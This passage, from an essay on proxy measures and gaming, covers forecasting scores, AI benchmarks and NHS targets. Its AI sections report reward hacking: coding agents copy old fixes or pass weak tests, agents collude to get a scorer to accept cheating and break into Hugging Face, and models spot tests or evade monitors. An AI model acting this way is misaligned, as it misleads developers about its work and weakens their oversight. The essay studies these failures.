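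More questions make lying less attractive. With 100 events instead of ten, our exaggerator would need more than 80 to happen, and the chance of that is about six in a million. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a post by a participant in one of the original tournaments, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck anyway. But organisers who need 100 questions with prompt answers will be drawn to subjects that supply them easily. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, note that earlier attempts to generate questions automatically relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices. Their system uses AI agents to write more varied questions, but their company, FutureSearch, reports that only 1,499 of 14,073 candidates passed its checks for quality, ambiguity, resolvability,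 difficulty and duplication.

Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing what to forecast. Even someone who knows the exact probability expects a score of p(1 − p), which is highest, and therefore worst, when p is a half. If her average so far is 0.16, any question with a probability between 20 and 80 per cent would probably make it worse, so she has an incentive to avoid those questions. They may be the ones an official most wants help with. Where a platform adds up points instead of averaging them, forecasters have the opposite incentive, to answer everything. One of the two authors, then among the top 50 forecasters on the platform Metaculus, thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the crowd's median without thinking. Such copying makes the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news, because people who copy it rarely return to update their own.

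A reward for beating others also discourages people from sharing what they know. Nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had left comments on 21 per cent or fewer of the questions they answered. One top forecaster said he had cut back on commenting, especially in tournaments with prize money, because it was better for him not to share. In such cases, officials who use the forecasts never learn the reasons behind them, even if every probability is honest.

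Sometimes the scoring rule itself is faulty. When Sempere and Lawsen wrote, several platforms, including Good Judgment Open, averaged a forecaster's score over the days that a question stayed open. Take an event that has a 10 per cent chance of happening in two weeks' time, and otherwise will not happen at all during the year. If it happens, the question closes and the forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2 weeks out of 52. A forecaster who reports r for those weeks, and zero afterwards, wants to minimise

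0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²

A forecaster who believes there is a 10 per cent chance gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting about 74 per cent. Sempere and Lawsen point out that the same scoring fault could have affected a question about nuclear war at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, when an accurate probability would have been most valuable.

They found a pattern consistent with this in forecasts of whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, which started suspiciously high. They doubt anyone was gaming the rule on purpose. People who see that high early forecasts earn good scores may learn to make them.

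### When will AI be "general"?

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, need a rule for deciding when it has arrived. In one of two well-known Metaculus questions, a single system counts as "weakly general" AI if it can pass a version of the Turing test (seeming human in conversation), do well on a test of ambiguous sentences and a school mathematics exam, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the other, the "first general AI system" must pass a harder Turing test, answer expert questions, write code and assemble a model car from instructions. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the weaker system in August 2028 and the stronger one in October 2032.

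The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, uses a different standard. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such an AI arrives before 2100, the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The experts gave an 80 per cent chance of arrival before 2100, so their forecasts imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

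Forecasts of "AGI by 2028" and "AGI by 2050" differ partly because they define AGI differently and partly because different people answered, so the gap is not simply a disagreement about how fast AI is improving. The definitions also require different abilities, so one is not just a stricter version of another. A system that replaced every lawyer and accountant would not count on Metaculus if it could not build the model car, and a system that built the car might be a mediocre lawyer. The date for weakly general AI may also depend on whether a company tests its best system on an old video game.

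Other goals are almost impossible to define. For a study of disagreement about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted a broad definition of existential catastrophe that included a dystopia from which humanity never recovers. Its researchers could not write satisfactory resolution criteria for this, so they limited the question to extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", such as a human population below one million for at least a million years. Advisers who were worried about AI thought this covered enough of the risk. But nobody will ever settle such a question by waiting, and a stable worldwide tyranny would not count, however bad it was.

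The wording changed some answers substantially, but the two sides remained far apart under either version. The sceptics' median was 0.12 per cent for existential catastrophe but 1 per cent for an event that kills more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years. The worried group gave that event 32 per cent.

### Measuring progress in hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, avoids the word "general" by measuring a model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then estimates how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

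Unlike most AI test scores, a time horizon in hours means something to people outside the field, and anyone can plot it against the calendar and extend the line. Anthropic did this in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which put the doubling time at roughly four months and said that, if the trend holds, AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks in 2027. The time horizon has become a stand-in for AI progress as a whole, including work very unlike METR's tasks. To score a model on many tasks, METR needs ones with clear instructions and a checkable result, which rules out work such as an afternoon spent calming an angry client.

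The number also depends on decisions that the graph doesn't show. In June 2026, METR estimated a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. For example, a model might succeed honestly in 40 per cent of attempts at 16-hour tasks, cheat in 30 per cent and fail in the rest. If the testers count cheating as failure, its success rate is 40 per cent and its time horizon is below 16 hours. If they discard those attempts, the rate is 57 per cent, and if they count them as successes, it is 70 per cent. In both of those cases, the time horizon is above 16 hours.

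The choice of how to score cheating can change the estimate from 11.3 to 270 hours, a difference of about four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR described its June figures as not robust. It had already warned in May that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures shouldn't be taken literally. It does not appear to have published a newer estimate. A forecaster asked when the time horizon will reach a month therefore has to predict METR's choice of tasks and scoring rules as well as progress in the technology.

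### Has forecasting improved any decisions?

Better forecasts are meant to lead to better decisions, but people in the field disagree about whether they have. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post by a former top-ranked forecaster on the Manifold prediction market, estimates that effective altruist funders have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The author can point to other grants that got hens out of cages and prevented deaths from malaria, but sees no comparable case where a forecast demonstrably led to a better decision. He thinks forecasting survives partly because it is an enjoyable game that feels productive.

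The executive director of the Swift Centre, which runs forecasting workshops for governments, complains in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that forecasters spend weeks on the wording of resolution criteria, while senior officials often do not know which risks they should be looking at. He adds that officials care little whether a forecaster is 2 per cent more accurate than a rival. In his experience, a probability is most useful when two colleagues discover that theirs are 40 points apart and have to explain why, a benefit that a Brier score does not measure.

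The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute's work has informed AI companies' safety policies and senior American national security officials, but that most details are confidential. He also concedes that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and that the field's impact has been far from what he hoped. He considers think tanks a fair comparison, since their influence is also diffuse and hard to measure. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* doubted that private influence could make up for the forecasting platforms' underwhelming public results.

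Both men have spent years on forecasting, so the critic is arguing against his own status and the chief executive is defending his job. This makes the criticism more credible, but it is not evidence about the confidential cases. Public examples would be lacking if forecasts had no effect, and also if the officials who used them kept quiet. A better test would be to give forecasts to randomly chosen decision-makers and compare their choices with those of the others. One contributor to the discussion, who is involved with another forecasting platform, knew of no completed trial of this kind but was working on one.

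In the meantime, the institute tracks how often prominent sources cite its research and has set targets for increasing the number. Citations are easier to count than improved decisions, but an official can cite a forecast to support a choice she has already made. The chief executive gives one public example of forecasts influencing a decision. Forecasters in the institute's tournament on existential risk predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests, and he says this helped persuade the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to pay for better tests.

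## How does AI development come to serve its own scores?

AI companies use one score to train a model, use others to compare it with rival models, and count code or papers to judge how fast their research is going. Their goals, such as an assistant that helps people or a model that can do an engineer's job, are harder to measure. The companies can also optimize for a score far more intensively than a ministry can, because a computer can check thousands of attempts in the time a teacher takes to mark one.

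### Training a model to please another model

Developers want a chatbot to give answers that people find helpful, but people cannot judge the millions of answers it produces in training. Developers instead pay people to compare a limited number of answers, two at a time, and train a second model to predict their choices. This reward model can score any answer. In the usual design, if one answer scores two points more than another, the model predicts that a person would prefer it about 88 per cent of the time. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The score is only a prediction of approval, and people sometimes approve of answers that merely look good.

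If developers optimise a chatbot's scores too hard, the scores may rise while the answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when this happens. The study used GPT-3 models, which are now long out of date, but later researchers still build on its design. Tracking the true quality of the answers would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers defined true quality as the score given by a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90,000 of these choices to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against a smaller model and recorded how the gold score changed.

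They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers to the same request and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one, so the chatbot does not change. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm alters the chatbot step by step to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To measure how far each method had gone, they used the KL divergence from the starting model. For each answer, divide its probability after optimisation by its probability before, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers that the optimised system gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. In best-of-n sampling it depends only on n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, and the starting model's average score set to zero, the gold score closely followed these formulas:

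best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α determines how fast the true score rises at first, and β determines how soon the gains disappear. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score in best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, where it is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and is back to zero at d = 4. The following values are these distances converted into numbers of answers.

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
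|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| about 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The score from the smaller reward model rises with each row of the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would think 60,000 answers were much better than 150. The values of α and β here are invented, but Gao and colleagues tested the formula. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

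Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the example, halving β to 0.125 would move the peak to d = 4 and double its height. The distance at which the gain vanishes also depends on the method. It is twice the distance of the peak in best-of-n sampling and about 2.7 times that distance in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs much more distance for the same improvement, so the same value of d does not mean the same pressure under both methods.

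### Why the true score falls

If the errors were independent and normally distributed, regressional failure would make the true score rise more slowly than the proxy, but would not make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal failure. For example, longer answers may tend to be better among those that people compare, so the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the comparisons. In other experiments, the researchers had seen chatbots write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

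Gao and colleagues' results may not hold when people make the choices instead of a gold model. The gold model's choices were perfectly consistent, and the smaller models shared its GPT-3 architecture, so they may have matched it more closely than they would match a person. The design also leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those people's choices perfectly would still have given the trick a high score.

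A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), studied methods that train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The true score, this time GPT-4's judgement, again rose and then fell. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

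*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimisation" only for the range in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Proxy failure starts earlier, because even while the true reward is still rising, it rises less than the proxy reward.

### When a more capable model does worse

In these experiments the true score declined gradually, and it peaked at almost the same distance for a chatbot of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that failures can also be abrupt and can get worse as models grow. They trained software agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulations (traffic, a Covid-19 outbreak, blood-sugar control and an Atari video game) and compared the results with a true reward. As they made the agents larger, the true reward fell in five of the nine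 cases, and in four of those the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

In one traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten the average journey, but the proxy was the average speed of the cars. An agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a side road. Smaller agents merged and slightly slowed the other traffic, whereas larger ones stopped their cars on the side road and never merged.

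Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join, each with 10 kilometres to go. If the waiting car merges, all 21 travel at 90 kilometres an hour, and the average journey takes 6.7 minutes. If it stops for an hour, the other 20 travel at 100. The average speed of all 21 cars while it is stopped is 95, but the average journey takes 8.9 minutes because the waiting car takes 66. An engineer who had tested only the smaller agents would have seen average speed rise and journey times fall together.

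The kind of flaw in the proxy seems to matter. In four of the nine cases, the proxy included everything in the true reward but weighted some of it wrongly, and the true reward fell in only one of these as the agents grew. In the other five, the proxy left something out, replaced it with something else or measured it in only part of the system, and the true reward fell in four. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and one of the wrongly weighted rewards did cause harm when the agent trained for longer. The researchers also built the flaws in deliberately, so five failures in nine cases don't show how often ordinary rewards fail.

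Greater ability sometimes helped. In the Atari game, larger agents rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better and scored higher in the game. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start while the game continued, which let them survive without flying anywhere.

### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

Developers can often train a coding agent, a model that can read files and run commands, by giving it a faulty program and rewarding it if its version passes a set of tests. This method doesn't need a reward model, which predicts approval, so it avoids that model's errors. But an agent can pass the tests without learning to repair anything.

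Many of the faults come from real projects in which a programmer has already fixed them. If the fix is still on the computer, such as in the project's record of past changes, the agent can copy it. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which agents used exposed code in 12 per cent of their attempts at one group of tasks, but in 43 per cent of the rewarded attempts. Training strengthens rewarded behaviour, so it favoured copying. The researchers removed the exposed code and protected the test files against tampering.

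Other benchmarks can help to reveal the problem. The AI company Poolside reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that one of its models improved by 20 per cent over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark. The result would have looked like a breakthrough if the company had used only that benchmark, but the model did not improve in the same way on others. The agent had been searching the project's history for the reference solution.

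An agent can also earn an undeserved reward without copying anything. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, and found that 28.5 per cent had tests weak enough to accept a wrong fix. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, the pass rate on these tasks was 14 percentage points higher than on sound tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Some of that difference may come from honest but incomplete attempts, but accepting them still makes the scores too high.

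Whether a model copies an old fix or passes weak tests with an incomplete repair, the developer trains it on rewards it didn't earn by solving the problem. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Blocking access to the old fix prevents copying, but weak tests would still accept incomplete repairs. Better tests would catch those repairs but still accept a copied fix that works.

### How often do AI systems cheat?

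Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely, even for the same model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But *SpecBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hacked 84 per cent of the time on Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks that involve writing fast code for graphics chips. The tasks and the definitions of reward hacking differ, so neither figure is a general rate for Opus 4.5.

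How often a model cheats also doesn't show how much the cheating distorts its score. In the Kernel-Bench results, GPT-5.1-Codex cheated in 70.5 per cent of cases, less often than Opus 4.5, but had the largest average gap between its proxy score and its real one. The gap also grew as agents took more steps, which is the expected effect of stronger optimisation pressure.

Unclear instructions also influence reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents and found reward hacking in all of them, far more often on ambiguous problems. When a task has several reasonable readings, it is harder to tell whether an agent exploited the tests or misunderstood the task. But all three agents also gamed the tests on some unambiguous problems.

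Anthropic has tested its models on coding tasks that they cannot complete honestly. According to a summary of its April 2026 results in hugobowne's *Reward Hacking*, Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 37.5 per cent of cases, or 20 per cent when told not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 45 per cent, or 37.5 per cent when told not to. All Things How reports that Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, also cheated in 45 per cent, but in only 12.5 per cent when told not to. Opus 4.7 was therefore no more honest by default, but it responded much better to the instruction. These rates would be misleading as estimates for everyday work, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task.

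*EvilGenie* found that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less often on a single fixed benchmark as their ability rose, although Pan and colleagues' results might suggest that cheating will become more common as models improve. Developers can train models not to cheat, and a more capable model may also have less need to cheat because it can solve more of the problems.

Companies' models differ widely in how often they game their scores. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested recent models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the score in 0.8 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan says it funds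 its public assessments and determines their conclusions itself. A low rate is encouraging, but it covers only the kinds of cheating that the testers thought to look for. If companies start training their models to do well in this comparison, it will become another proxy.

AI agents can go well outside their assigned task in pursuit of a score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that the agents had worked together for days to get the test's scorer to accept cheating, as summarised in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

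### The coding tests that broke

A company needs a benchmark to judge whether a new model is better than the last one. For coding, the industry relied heavily on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and remove those with faults. The model receives a description of a problem and the unfixed code, and it passes if its repair satisfies a set of hidden tests.

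According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark at first gave a strong signal of progress. Later the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. Engineers examined 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one task, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another, the description covered one problem but the tests checked fixes for three.

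Those 82 tasks are about 16 per cent of the benchmark. If they were all impossible to solve honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, so a model at 80.9 per cent could gain little by programming better. The real limit is uncertain, because some of the faulty tasks were very difficult rather than impossible, and the engineers did not examine the tasks that o3 usually passed.

A model could still score higher if it had seen the answers. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce an original fix or exact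 details of a task. The software projects are public, so the solutions had probably reached the training data without anyone intending to cheat.

Training on public test material is sometimes acceptable. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected an earlier statement and said that it had trained the model on both the public training and public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. The scores it reported came from a separate set of puzzles that it had not used in training, so they did not come from memorised answers, although practice on similar puzzles may have helped.

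OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on that benchmark rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then examined its 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Human-supervised AI agents flagged 27.4 per cent as broken, and experienced engineers flagged 34.1 per cent. Some tests rejected correct fixes, while others accepted incomplete ones.

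If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have earned at least 10 percentage points on broken tasks, since the sound ones make up only 70 per cent of the total. It might have passed them by submitting an incomplete repair, guessing an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or remembering or finding the original fix. The score doesn't show which, and a developer cannot correct for this by adding or subtracting the same number of points for every model.

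Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the coding-tool company Cursor tried to measure one of these explanations. Cursor examined Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and found that in 63 per cent of them the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. After Cursor sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, according to the software company Hyrax (2026).

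If the 63 per cent figure applies to the same runs, the model looked up the answer for about 55 of its 87 points but lost only 14 when it could no longer do so. This suggests it could have solved about three quarters of the copied tasks without copying. That estimate is probably too high, because the model may have remembered some of those fixes from its training. On the other hand, restricting the internet may also have blocked legitimate research, which would have lowered the estimate.

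Other models' scores fell much less under the stricter conditions. Hyrax reports that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each lost about one point, so looking up answers had not inflated their original scores much, although the broken tasks remained. Cursor sells its own coding model, so it has an interest in how rivals' scores look, but its model's score also dropped.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions. Researchers have since published *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version they describe as cleaner and harder to game.

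### What a correct benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark can be accurate and still omit things that users care about. METR (2025) looked at AI agents' code that had passed human-written tests, and estimated that a person would still need an average of 26 minutes, and never less than 15, to make each piece fit to use. The projects' own developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the same tasks, so the repairs would take about a third as long as the original work. METR calls the estimates very rough, and the agents are now more than a year old. The core of the program often worked, and the remaining work came from project needs that the tests did not check, not from cheating.

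The same can happen to a company that is trying to improve its score. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, the AI company Cognition reports that a new model scored 11 per cent higher than its predecessor on SWE-Bench Pro, but also tended to overthink and to check its work excessively. Cognition says that such benchmarks do not capture what a model is like to use. For example, a customer would notice the wait while an agent checks the same line five times, but the score does not measure it.

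Some wrong scores are just mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly (OpenAI, 2026).

A model can also have two different scores on the same benchmark that are both correct. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps available while it works.

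A company choosing a model to buy for use with its own software might learn more from the 62.7 per cent score, while someone who wants to know what Astra can do at its best might prefer the 99.9 per cent score. Neither figure is evidence of cheating, but it would be a mistake to compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with a competitor's score on the standard harness and attribute the whole difference to the models. METR's time horizon also depends on scoring decisions that the headline number does not show.

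### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Companies also use benchmarks to judge whether a model is safe. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared many AI models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general ability, and found that more capable models scored better on many of these benchmarks. A company could therefore present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety.

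Some results from 2026 do not follow that pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was more capable than Opus 5 in coding and several other areas, but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models in one set of tests. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, describes it as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. If these tests measured only general ability, both models should have done better on them.

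This does not establish that a good score predicts safe behaviour in use. One way to find out is to monitor the model outside the tests, as Anthropic did when its own staff used Mythos 5.1. It found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses. But it also found that the model was unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which it took as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor. The figure may therefore be low partly because the monitoring missed some cases.

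Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial failure in their experiments, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often in its written reasoning than an earlier OpenAI model did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this made its safety tests less useful. Astra may behave just as well when it does not suspect a test, but Apollo's results can't show whether it does.

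A safety test can also become too easy to be informative. Anthropic measures how well its models could run a covert influence campaign, and a high score would count towards classifying a model as more dangerous. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of the thresholds for that classification. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its upper limit and used simulated people instead of real ones. Both objections are reasonable, but the second would have applied equally to a low score, which might have reassured everyone. A company that decides what a score means after seeing it can dismiss an unwelcome result without intending to.

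### Counting code

AI companies say that their models are speeding up their research, and the easiest thing to count is code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is a large change in how the company's engineers work, but it is much less clear how much it has sped up the research.

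Claude's share of a team's code can rise because Claude replaces the team's work or because it adds to it. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines of code a week. If Claude now writes 800 of them and the team writes 200, Claude's share is 80 per cent, and the team has saved time but produces no more code. If the team still writes 1,000 lines and Claude adds 4,000, the share is also 80 per cent, but the team has saved no time and has five times as much code to maintain. Whether it is better off depends on whether the extra lines do anything useful.

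Even in the first case, the time saved may be modest. If an engineer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and no longer has to write 80 per cent of it, she saves 8 hours. She then does the same work in 32 hours, which makes her 25 per cent faster. If she spends 3 hours checking Claude's code, the gain falls to about 14 per cent. To double her speed, she would have to save 20 hours. She spent only 10 writing code, so she would also need help with the rest of her job, such as deciding which experiments to run and working out why they failed.

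Data from outside the AI companies show a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If a team's activity rose by 180 per cent and its releases by 30 per cent, each release would involve more than twice as much activity as before, but a manager who rewarded activity would think the team's output had nearly tripled.

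The extra activity may still be useful, since some of it may go into unfinished software or into better versions of programs that the same people already download. Downloads are also only a proxy for usefulness. They can leave out tools that companies build for their own staff, and a program that saves lives in a few hospitals may have fewer downloads than a popular game. But if AI had made developers nearly three times as useful to the public, one would expect at least some sign of it in the software people choose to use.

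Anthropic itself considers more than the amount of code. It reports in its September system card for Opus 5.5 that the model is still far from substituting for its researchers and engineers, and that internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. These findings are compatible with Claude writing most of the code, and with a substantial acceleration, such as research going 1.8 times as fast.

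*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a later METR report that estimated the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerns an internal model more advanced than the released Claude Mythos 5.2, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability. He argues that Anthropic could not confidently conclude from this estimate that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the company's threshold for automated research, which is a twofold acceleration. With an estimate so close to the threshold, whether a model reaches it may depend more on how someone measures the speed of research than on anything the model does.

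## What happens when policy is written in terms of what can be counted?

A company can replace a faulty benchmark within weeks, but a government may need years to change a number it has written into a law or a national target. In the meantime, hospitals or companies have to work to the old number. Some of the best evidence on how they respond comes from English health care in the early 2000s.

### Four hours and eight minutes

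From 2001 the government gave each National Health Service (NHS) trust in England a yearly rating of zero to three stars. Trusts were the bodies that ran hospitals, ambulances and other services. The rating depended heavily on a few key targets, several of them for waiting times. The government published the ratings, and managers who missed the targets risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet production planning.

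The reported figures improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. By the second quarter of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were coming. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. After this became a key target for the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent within a year. The target seems to have achieved little without consequences attached. Welsh services had the same target but no star ratings, and they stayed at about 50 per cent, according to Bevan and Hood's companion article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006).

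Some of the improvement in English ambulance response times existed only in the records. Inspectors found evidence that staff in a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer, but these trusts' records had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. Trusts also differed over what counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10 per cent of their emergency calls in that category and others more than 50 per cent.

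There were also strong allegations that some services had moved their depots from the countryside to the towns. Suppose a service gets 800 urgent calls from towns and 200 from villages, and reaches 60 per cent of the town calls and 50 per cent of the village calls in time, or 580 of the 1,000. After it moves its depots, it reaches 90 per cent of the town calls but only 15 per cent of the village calls in time. That makes 750, exactly enough to meet the 75 per cent target. More patients get a fast ambulance than before, but a villager's chance of getting one has fallen from one in two to about one in seven, and the total does not show this.

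Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside A&E until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a separate target, for finding patients a bed, by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients had spent less than four hours in A&E, whereas only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said so. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but the share who reported spending less than four hours had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, so patients noticed an improvement too.

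The worst harm that Bevan and Hood describe occurred in work that no target covered. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and this is probably an underestimate. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort away from unmeasured work, although the builder in their example only neglects the details.

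Bevan and Hood could not estimate how common gaming was. Much of the data came from the trusts the government was rating, and nobody audited it systematically. They call this the "audit hole" and remark that a suspicious reader might think ministers preferred not to look.

### Did patients benefit?

Later researchers had better comparisons. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt the regime of targets and sanctions. They found that the targets cut the average wait for planned hospital treatment by 13 days, with much larger cuts among the longest waits. Hospitals took some patients off the lists, temporarily or permanently, but did not appear to neglect emergency care, and the quality of care did not fall on the measures the researchers examined. This result is compatible with Bevan and Hood's,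 because 25 patients losing their sight at one hospital would hardly change a national average. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied A&E waits at all 155 English hospital trusts and found dramatic improvements between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the side effects critics had predicted.

But shorter waits are still only a proxy for health. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) investigated whether the four-hour target had saved lives. They had no systematic records of waits from before the target, and every English hospital was subject to it, so they used the pattern of waits under the target. Without the target, the number of patients leaving A&E would change smoothly from one minute of waiting to the next, but a very large number left just before the four-hour mark. They estimated what the smooth pattern would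 have been and attributed the difference to the target.

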